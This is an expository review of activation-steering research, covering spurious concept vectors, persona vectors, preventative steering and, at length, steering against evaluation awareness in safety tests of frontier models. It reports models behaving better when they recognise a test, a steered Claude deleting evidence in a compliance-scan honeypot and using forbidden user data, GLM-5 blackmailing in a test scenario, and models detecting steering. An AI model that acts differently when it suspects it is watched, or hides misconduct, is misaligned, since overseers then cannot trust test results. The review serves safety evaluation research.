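Two vectors that each leave $q$ unchanged must then also leave it unchanged when added together. A single threshold is enough to break this rule. Suppose a later layer starts the third task only when the two numbers in an activation add up to more than 1.5. Starting from zero, adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone doesn't reach the threshold, but adding both does. Real models contain many such nonlinear steps.

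One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because he searched for ones that behave this way. He replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely. That is a reasonable request, but his experiments show only that a direction can have several unrelated effects. They don't measure how often this happens with a CAA vector that nobody designed for it. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts.

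A good result at strength 1 is weak evidence that a vector will work at strength 3, and good results from testing two vectors separately are weak evidence that they will work together. Hewitt recommends expecting a model to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and relying on thorough evaluation.

### Risk-taking or large numbers?

A vector can also have a consistent effect for a reason its name does not indicate. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues used nine methods to build vectors for risk-taking and tested them on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, October 2026). They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon. In both, going further brings a larger reward and a greater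 risk of losing it. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take various risks.

The table shows how often the vectors had a clear effect in the intended direction, meaning an effect well outside the range produced by random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
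| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 | weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Vectors built from descriptions such as "seeks thrills and adventure" made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks. Vectors built from the models' choices increased their risk-taking without changing how they described themselves, and kept only 7 percent of their effect when moved from one game to the other. Only the instructions seemed to act on something general enough to affect both games and questionnaires.

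One of those instructions was "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which also asks for a large number. To see how much this mattered, the researchers built 12 directions for superficial features of the tasks, including one from "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". On its own, that direction had a larger effect on the card game than the vector from the instruction to take risks. They then removed these features from each steering vector. For a single feature with direction $\hat q$, the operation is

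$$v \mapsto v - (v \cdot \hat q)\,\hat q$$

so removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (2, 1) leaves (0, 1).

Across both games and all four models, the instruction vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, or 14 percent by another way of averaging. Most of the loss came from the directions for large quantities. The remaining effect was not clearly distinguishable from zero at any of five strengths. The instruction vectors kept more of their effect on the questionnaires, about 65 percent, and the choice-based vectors kept 74 percent of their effect on the games.

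Removing the demand for large numbers may also have removed part of the real concept, because players take risks in this game by turning over many cards. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. But a general disposition to take risks should leave something behind after the removal, and very little was left.

They also combined a vector that changes behaviour with one that changes self-description, pointing the second in the opposite direction. The model's self-reports and behaviour then moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. A researcher who checked a "risk" vector only by asking the model about itself could therefore mistake the direction of its effect on behaviour.

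### Useful without being the concept

Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering still works and that its limitation is "representational, not functional". A vector can be useful even if it isn't a direction the model itself uses to represent anything.

This reply is convincing when the effect itself is the goal and someone has measured it under the conditions of use. A developer who wants a model to turn over more cards doesn't need to care whether the vector means "risk" or "many". The comparisons between steering and prompting also remain valid, because they score what the model writes and don't depend on what the vectors represent. The same goes for the honesty vectors that Herbster's group tested on MASK, since the evidence for them is the change in how often the model lied.

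A vector's name can mislead a developer who uses it to predict what the vector will do in a new setting. If they believe a vector carries "risk-taking", they will expect it to work on balloons after seeing it work on cards. If they know only that it increased the number of cards, they need to test it on balloons. The spurious biases that Tan and colleagues found behind the variation between questions cause the same problem, because an effect that depends on a "Yes" may disappear in answers without one.

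If a direction changes a behaviour more than random directions do, the model's later layers respond to it in a way that affects that behaviour. This doesn't establish that the model itself uses the direction to represent the concept, because directions 70 degrees away can change the behaviour nearly as much.

Safety tests that use a vector to suppress evaluation awareness depend most heavily on the vector matching its name. Researchers want to learn how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so they can't use that behaviour to check whether the vector suppressed the awareness. If a steered model misbehaves more, it may have stopped recognising the test, or the vector may have weakened its refusals directly. Vectors unrelated to evaluation awareness have also changed the results of such tests.

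## Steering in safety assessments of frontier models

AI companies test new models for misbehaviour before releasing them, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that, to try to correct for this, it had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness and repeated some of its tests. Later experiments on open models support the general approach, but they show that a vector made from two sentences about a bookshelf can change the results as much as a vector about testing.

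### Tests that models recognise

Many of these tests are honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a motive to do something wrong. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and learns from emails that a compliance scan may uncover its own misconduct. It could delete the evidence during a maintenance window, when the system keeps no log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on the model's abilities and safety, gives results for 100 honeypots. The model took no misaligned action (one its developers wouldn't want) in any of them, but more than 80 percent of its answers included a remark that it seemed to be in a test.

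The perfect score could mean that the model is well behaved or that it is good at spotting honeypots. Counting the answers that mention a test doesn't show which, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two later Claude models. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

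Models don't always behave more safely when they recognise a test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that using steering to raise or lower test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the model. Other researchers have added or removed remarks about testing in models' written reasoning. In one case this changed how often models acted covertly, and in another it had little effect on their answers. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of test awareness on each new model.

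### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried 14 vectors, ten of which were SAE components. Four of these ten had become more active on misalignment tests during the model's training. They were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers chose the other six less systematically, for instance by looking at which components were active when the model mentioned a test. One of these six was labelled "living in a simulation or dream".

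The remaining four vectors each came from a single pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. This method is close to the one Turner's group introduced in 2023, which CAA's developers later found to be inconsistent and sensitive to wording.

The researchers steered the model away from the concepts of fiction or testing at every token. Each of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests much less often in the honeypots, but their effects on its behaviour varied. The table shows the range across vectors for three sets of scenarios.

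| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Most vectors gave a rate of 0 or between 1 and 5 percent on the general honeypots, where 1 percent is a single answer. The sabotage test had 50 prompts, so a few percent there is one or a few answers. Only the largest increases are clear evidence of an effect.

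In the compliance-scan scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of being tested, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. They take this as a sign that the unsteered model may have recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. The researchers acknowledge that the vector might simply have made it reason less well.

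The researchers steered with ten random SAE components of the same length as the ten chosen ones to check whether any strong steering would have the same effect. The random components reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This check is useful, but the researchers didn't scale the four prompt-based vectors to a standard length, so the random components aren't a matched comparison for them. They also set the steering strength by trial and error, seeking the largest visible effect that didn't garble the text.

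Ten is a small number of comparison vectors as well. If an intended vector were really no different from $n$ comparison vectors, it would still have the largest effect with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is 9 percent for ten. Several of Anthropic's vectors did better than all ten random ones, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They aren't independent successes, though, since the researchers picked some of the SAE components for their similarity to the prompt-based vectors.

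In a second experiment, another AI model acted as an auditor, setting up 50 scenarios and holding long conversations with Claude. Steering with several of the vectors increased the behaviour that the auditor flagged, and the largest increases were well outside the range for random components. When steered away from "fake or suspicious content", Claude trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use", while noting that this broke the rules. The additional misbehaviour consisted of Claude going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and Anthropic saw no sign of it pursuing harmful goals of its own.

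The researchers repeated the honeypot tests on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training. This version was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. They infer that training made the final model better behaved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

They also looked for evidence that didn't involve steering. They took 1,000 of the earlier version's honeypot answers, excluded any that mentioned a test, and compared those in which the model behaved well with those in which it didn't. The activity of the four components that had grown during training predicted the difference slightly better than chance. A steering artefact can't explain this result, but the components accounted for very little of the variation.

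Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It pointed out that this needn't involve deception, since noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. It was also reassured that the steered model generally behaved at least as well as its predecessors. However, it compared a steered Sonnet 4.5 with an unsteered Sonnet 4. If the older model also behaved better when it recognised a test, steering might have worsened its behaviour too, so a fair comparison would steer both.

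The researchers couldn't rule out that their vectors captured ethical behaviour as well as evaluation awareness. They thought this unlikely, partly because the prompts used to create the vectors don't mention good or bad conduct. They recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Steering had a larger role in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February. The company used it in automated audits, honeypots and tests of deception and sycophancy, and to try to estimate how often the model recognised a test without saying so. It also used steering in a test of biology knowledge, where the usual worry is that a model might hide a dangerous ability when it knows it is being tested.

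Evaluation awareness had by then become a practical obstacle for outside testers. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received early versions of Opus 4.6 in late January. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, partly because of the model's strong evaluation awareness. Steering can't help testers who lack access to a model's activations.

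Anthropic was still working with such directions in April 2026, when its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 described one that contrasts prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment (ordinary use).

### Models whose behaviour in use is known

No one can verify the Claude results, because no one knows how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model organism, a model with a known property that they can try to detect or change. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described it as behaving this way. The finished model also treated any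 interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test.

Adding a steering vector made the model write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. This is the best evidence so far that steering can counter evaluation awareness, because the correct result was known in advance and steering moved the model towards it. But the behaviour tested was the use of type hints, which is harmless, and the model had learned an explicit rule about when to use them. A frontier model's restraint in a honeypot probably has several causes, only some of which depend on recognising the test.

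*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a second model organism, which separates awareness from behaviour more cleanly. It is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B trained on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol therefore shows, for each prompt, whether the model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

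The researchers tried to suppress this recognition with a vector based on the prompts of Hua and colleagues. They built the vector from the model before the additional training and added it at six layers. For comparison, they told the model in its system prompt either that it was in deployment or that the interaction was not an evaluation. The table shows how often the symbol appeared, in percent, on some of the 14 datasets in this comparison.

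| Dataset | No intervention | Vector | "Deployment" prompt | "Not an evaluation" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 19.8 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 0.4 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

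The vector did better than the "deployment" prompt on all 14 datasets. The "not an evaluation" prompt did better than the vector on ten, tied on three and lost on one by a tenth of a point. The largest differences were on knowledge and reasoning questions, whose format makes it obvious that they come from a test. The model often still recognized this when the vector was applied. The researchers suggest that the "deployment" prompt was weak because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

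A simple instruction may not work as well on a frontier model. The organism had learned a rule that ties the symbol to evaluation, so it had a reason to omit the symbol when told that there was no evaluation. A model that has learned to be suspicious of honeypots has no reason to believe such a statement. Tests on the organism also provide little evidence about honeypots. In a set of scenarios like those Anthropic used, the symbol appeared in only 0.4 percent of answers even when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, so there was almost nothing for a vector to suppress.

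Developers would also like to confirm that a vector has removed the awareness and not just the talk about it. The researchers used the organism to test whether a probe could do this, by predicting from the activations whether the symbol would appear. Just before the model began reasoning, the best of ten probes had a median score of 0.66 across four datasets, on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores, where guessing gives 0.5. The four directions built from contrastive prompts, including the one that steered best and the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56.

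The direction that steered best could thus barely detect what it was changing. In a safety test, a low reading along that direction wouldn't prove that the model has stopped recognising the test. The AxBench comparison had found the opposite problem, with directions that were excellent at detecting a concept but poor at producing it.

### The bookshelf vector

In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on GLM-5, an open model that outsiders can steer. The team had already seen signs that GLM-5 behaves differently in honeypots it recognises. The new experiments used a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. Following the procedure for Opus 4.6, the team steered all layers at once and checked that the model could still do mathematics and use software tools. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated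 news summary by Smith, describes the results.

For comparison, the team used pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom". The resulting vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector that contrasted evaluation with deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often wrote that it was in an evaluation.

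Like Anthropic's prompts, the sentences about the bookshelf don't mention good or bad conduct. The wording of a pair is therefore weak evidence that its vector doesn't affect ethical behaviour. Anthropic's random SAE components had produced no misaligned actions, but they are a different kind of comparison, because a vector made from two sentences may contain many things that a single SAE component doesn't. "Top" and "bottom" are also associated with quality, so the pair may be less neutral than it seems.

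Evaluation awareness may still matter despite the bookshelf result. Blackmail was absent where talk of evaluation was common, as one would expect if recognising the test restrains GLM-5 and the bookshelf vector happens to affect that recognition. But other results don't fit a simple account. Some vectors made the model mention tests less often and also made it less likely to misbehave in the answers that didn't mention one. The effects could also reverse as the steering strength increased, so testing only one or two strengths could mislead. Smith gives no blackmail rates, so it is hard to judge how large any of the effects were.

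The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected real differences between how Claude behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't. It wants more work before anyone relies on the experiments, and advises caution with safety claims based on steering. It also tried vectors meant to make the model treat a test as having a different purpose, such as measuring its abilities instead of its safety. In early results, these seemed at least as effective as vectors meant to hide the fact that it is a test.

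### Graded by a script or by a person

In 2026, researchers steered Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would check the answer, and the other said that a person would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill someone in a honeypot and more ruthless in text adventure games, although it deceived and manipulated other characters less. Steering towards the person generally had the opposite effects. The researchers suggested that training had given the model different personas for work graded by machines and work graded by people.

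A commenter noticed that the prompts differed in what was graded as well as in the grader. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged how good it was. The commenter made a separate direction for each difference, removed what the two had in common, and added a random vector of the same length as the original. The table gives the results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3, where positive means towards the script or correctness.

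| Vector | Murder rate (−0.3 / +0.3) | Leaking rate (−0.3 / +0.3) | TruthfulQA accuracy (−0.3 / +0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Script or person only | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.83 |
| Correctness or quality only | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| Random | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.86 |

In both honeypots, the difference between correctness and quality had a larger effect than the difference between a script and a person, so calling the original an "automated grading" vector leaves out much of what it does. But the researchers' follow-up suggests that the grader matters in some way. They built another vector from prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that didn't mention grading. Steering away from the human grader with that vector didn't increase misalignment in the honeypots, so the original effect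 seems to come from adding the script rather than removing the person.

The most worrying result is that reversing the random vector changed the rate at which the model leaked confidential information by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original vector. On TruthfulQA, reversing the random vector made almost no difference, while reversing the original changed accuracy by more than eight points. A vector's effect can therefore look specific to that vector on one test and not on another. Researchers need to run their comparison vectors on every test they report, especially on honeypots, where a small disturbance may be enough to change what the model does. The commenter used only one random vector and described the work as rushed, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general problem.

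Other commenters proposed comparisons with vectors built from simpler contrasts, such as a robot and a person, or an anxious mood and a relaxed one. These are harder tests than random vectors because they check whether a related but simpler idea has the same effect. The commenter who separated the two differences found that a vector for the general contrast between machines and people, with no mention of grading, had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with a version of the grading vector. A vector for the mention of grading alone had a similarity of zero.

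### Can a model notice the steering?

If a model noticed that it was being steered to suppress its evaluation awareness, the steering could alert it to the evaluation, since only someone studying the model would be likely to change its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it stood for. The best model detected 95.5 percent of vectors for concepts that weren't in its training, and named the concept correctly in 71.2 percent of cases. It reported no vectors in the unsteered control examples.

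The result shows that activations contain enough information for a model to notice steering. Because these models had special training, it doesn't show that Claude or any other model notices steering in ordinary tests. Models might also resist a vector without detecting it, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it sometimes broke off an off-topic answer and started again. A developer can look for open remarks about steering in the model's answers, but their absence wouldn't rule out that the model had noticed, just as a model's silence about being tested doesn't rule out evaluation awareness.

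### What a changed result can establish

Suppose a model recognises a test in a proportion $r$ of runs. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then

$$p = r\,p_{\text{aware}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{unaware}}$$

where $p_{\text{aware}}$ and $p_{\text{unaware}}$ are the rates when it does and doesn't recognise the test. A developer wants to know $p_{\text{unaware}}$, which should be closer to the rate in real use. The steered test measures $p$ before and after a change that is meant to lower $r$ and leave everything else alone.

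In an invented example, misbehaviour rises from 2 to 8 percent under steering. Two very different models would give this result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when aware of the test | 0% | 2% |
| Misbehaves when unaware | 10% | 2% |
| Recognises the test, before steering | 80% | 80% |
| Recognises the test, after steering | 20% | 80% |
| Direct effect of the vector | none | raises both rates to 8% |
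| Overall rate, before and after | 2%, then 8% | 2%, then 8% |

The unsteered test badly understated model A's misbehaviour, and the steered test still understated it a little because the model recognised some of the tests. For model B, the unsteered test was accurate and the vector caused the additional misbehaviour. Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, since a vector might stop model B from mentioning tests without affecting whether it recognises them.

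Comparison vectors help to tell them apart. If many vectors that disturb the model as much as the intended one leave the misbehaviour rate at 2 percent, a direct effect like model B's becomes less likely. The comparison should include both random vectors and vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, because GLM-5 reacted to a vector from sentences about a bookshelf. Even a large set can't exclude a direct effect that only the intended vector has, for example if the idea of a fictional scenario is linked to the idea that rules matter less. In that case, steering in the opposite direction, towards "real", should reduce misbehaviour even in a model that never considers whether it is being tested.

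An increase in misbehaviour is still useful to a developer who can't explain it. It shows that the model's good behaviour in that scenario is fragile, and it identifies scenarios worth making more realistic. It doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave in use.

If steering leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the model really stopped recognising the test. Sonnet 4.5's results on financial crimes are better evidence than most, because the unsteered model mentioned a test in only 10 percent of its answers and still did nothing wrong in the rest. The reassurance therefore doesn't depend mainly on the steering vector.

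Evaluators can also reduce evaluation awareness without steering, by changing the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness in honeypots depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing the system prompt's instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable models. Such changes don't edit the activations directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out what else a vector did. Anthropic also took its results for Sonnet 4.5 as a strong reason to build more realistic tests.

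## Behaviours that steering changes well

Steering works best on broad traits that affect a whole answer, such as sycophancy or extraversion, and on a few specific faults. A small Qwen model had one such fault, and its score on a mathematics test rose sixfold after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the Qwen model's weights. In November 2026, researchers at UC San Diego showed that the edit was a form of steering. Most of the favourable results are averages, though, and some are less impressive when compared with the right baseline.

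### Fifty behaviours on one model

In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, from double spacing and capital letters to personality traits, deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that didn't, paired every prompt with 20 questions, and took the difference in mean activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the written answers showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompting baseline was a one-line instruction telling the same model who or what to be.

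| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the facts of someone's life. Hallucination changed most, scoring over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. Some of that gap may come from a weak baseline, since prompting hardly changed hallucination in the original CAA tests either.

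Despite the high scores, steering produced less relevant and less coherent text than prompting. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, while coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If these averages include the strongest settings, which ruined the text, a developer who tuned the strength would see a smaller drop in both.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers varied the steering strength, stock characters and formatting peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. This order is nearly the reverse of the table's, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. The comparison also leaves out the unsteered model, which may already be agreeable and conscientious, so a score of 90.8 doesn't show how much the vector added.

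Among formatting rules, steering produced double spacing but often did worse than the baseline on capital letters. Steering at only one layer may be part of the reason. In tests by Heyman and Vandeputte, a fixed vector at one layer got four models to follow 11 to 19 percent of formatting instructions, barely more than the 7 to 12 percent they followed by chance without steering. Fixed vectors at every layer raised this to between 37 and 69 percent. On Mistral 7B, they worked better than prompting, with 69.2 percent of instructions followed against 61.8 percent.

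The number of training examples limited how strongly Bas and Novak could steer. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. About ten examples were enough to find the direction, but stronger steering needed a hundred or more. Random error in the average would explain this. If each example's difference contains random error of typical size $\sigma$, a vector built from $N$ examples and added at strength $\lambda$ brings in an error of about

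$$\frac{\lambda\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Using 100 examples instead of 10 would therefore allow about 3.2 times the steering strength for the same error, unless the vector itself ruins the text at a lower strength.

The raw distance between the two sets of examples didn't predict success (the correlation was −0.045). Braun and colleagues had found that separation did, but they divided the distance by the spread of the activations.

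### Persona vectors

Bas and Novak took their method from Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The user describes a trait in plain language, and software generates five instructions to show the trait, five to avoid it, and 40 questions. The model answers half of the questions under each instruction, and a judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the remaining answers that show the trait and those that avoid it. Because the activations come from written answers, answer letters can't bias the vector.

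Heyman and Vandeputte compared prompts with difference-in-means persona vectors, made with Anthropic's code. When the steered text had to be as coherent as prompted text, these vectors scored only 29 to 35 out of 100. When the researchers let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, the scores rose to 46.1 and 49.8 on two Llama models and 74.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Better training helped far more. Fixed vectors at every layer, trained to imitate a prompt, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 while staying as coherent as prompted text, and they beat the prompt on two of the three models. For these traits, fixed vectors can match a prompt without making the text less coherent.

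In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and gained at least 10 points at the highest steering strength. By that standard, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Most of the others, including empathy and all nine traits related to working as an agent, were already strong without steering. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most, and the results for the last two agree with Bas and Novak's.

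Ten points is a low threshold. gpt-oss also rated its own answers, although its ratings followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on a third model. Combining vectors was less dependable. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen towards two steerable traits at once, the traits in some pairs weakened each other.

Refusal is among the most dependably steered behaviours, and Goyal and Daumé report that steering consistently reduces the refusal of harmless requests.

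Personality questionnaires give the neatest results. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that scores rose almost in proportion to steering strength for every vector except "dependable", perhaps because the model was already conscientious. But questionnaires can overstate how well steering works, as they did for some of the risk-taking vectors Kocielnik's group tested.

Developers can also use a persona vector to monitor a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They measure how far the model's activations lie along the vector, without changing the activations. Difference in means detected concepts very well on AxBench but detected evaluation awareness poorly in the Qwen model organism, so each monitor needs its own test.

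### Steering during training

A third use of persona vectors, called preventative steering, is meant to limit how much of an unwanted trait a model learns from its fine-tuning data. The developer adds the trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies part of the change in activations that the weights would otherwise have to learn. For example, suppose the training answers require the activations to move 3 units along the trait's direction. If the vector supplies 2 of those units, the weights have to learn only 1, and only that 1 remains after the vector is removed.

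Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this independently in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the models' trait scores from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest steering. The last column gives the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after training on the hallucination data. The first figure is for training without steering and the second is for training with it.

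| Model | Sycophancy (%) | Hallucination (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0, then 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3, then 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2, then 6.3 |

Only sycophancy in Llama fell by more than half. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, which supports the original researchers' view that the method preserves general ability. The hallucination vector affected safety far more than hallucination. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector largely prevented this.

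The sycophancy vector also had unwanted side effects. The success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, and in another test the larger Qwen model complied with 59 percent of unsafe prompts, up from 42 percent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

Subtracting the vectors from the original models during use also brought every trait score below 6 percent. Coherence stayed above 89 percent except for hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40 percent. These models had never been trained on the bad data and their trait scores started no higher than 34 percent, so the result doesn't show that steering during use is better.

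A broader comparison also supports preventative steering. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models from five families on data that taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. Across nine such tests, preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to show the unwanted trait, were among the best existing methods at keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The researchers' own method, which replaces the vector with a small LoRA add-on, had better averages but wide confidence intervals.

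In three of the tests, no prompt could make the model show the unwanted trait beforehand. Preventative steering did well in two of them, while inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. A vector can therefore be useful in some cases where an instruction isn't.

### Vectors from a single example

Gradient descent can produce a vector from a single example. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) does this for models that read images. It selects an example that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, trains a vector on it, and adds the vector to the activations for every image token. The paper reports consistent improvements on inputs that weren't used to train the vector.

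It is uncertain how well a steering vector trained on a single text example generalises. Training on one TruthfulQA question produced a 10.5-point gain on the first version of Gemini 1.5 but not on the second. One answer places few constraints on a vector with thousands of entries, so the vector may encode the example's topic or wording as well as the intended behaviour.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) describes asking GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, which happened on 93 percent of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The researchers presented this as evidence that language models can read and write the weights of other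 networks directly.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs what Astra did. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference in mean activations, scaled to length 1, gave a looping direction $u$. Astra then edited a matrix $W$ in each of two layers, which turns a list of internal numbers $h$ into an addition to the residual stream. In each matrix it changed the 64 columns that contributed most to looping:

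$$w_j \mapsto w_j - 6\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

Let $v_j = -6\,(u \cdot w_j)$ for the edited columns and zero for the rest. The layer's new output is then

$$(W + u v^{\top})h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u$$

The edit therefore adds a multiple of one fixed direction, as a steering vector does, but the strength $v \cdot h$ changes from token to token. If $v \cdot h$ were −4 inside a loop and −0.1 in productive reasoning, the push away from looping would be 40 times as strong inside the loop.

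Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call Astra's edit context-dependent activation steering in their UC San Diego analysis, *A Closer Look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They improved on Astra's result by training the part that sets the strength. The equivalence between weight changes and steering extends beyond this edit. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which steering can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, to a first approximation. Astra's edit looks like ordinary steering research because its direction was found with contrastive pairs.

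The direction clearly mattered. In Astra's trials on practice problems, accuracy was about 9 percent before any edit, 12.5 percent with a random direction and 55 percent with the final edit. In Barry's own tests on MATH-500, an optimisation program that chose the columns and strengths in minutes scored 51.7 percent, about the same as the 50.9 percent from Astra's edit. The program scored 47.8 percent when it used a looping direction computed from Qwen's own answers. Wang and colleagues found that a direction computed from Astra's short invented texts worked substantially better than one computed from real answers, but the small difference in Barry's tests suggests that this depends on how the strengths are set.

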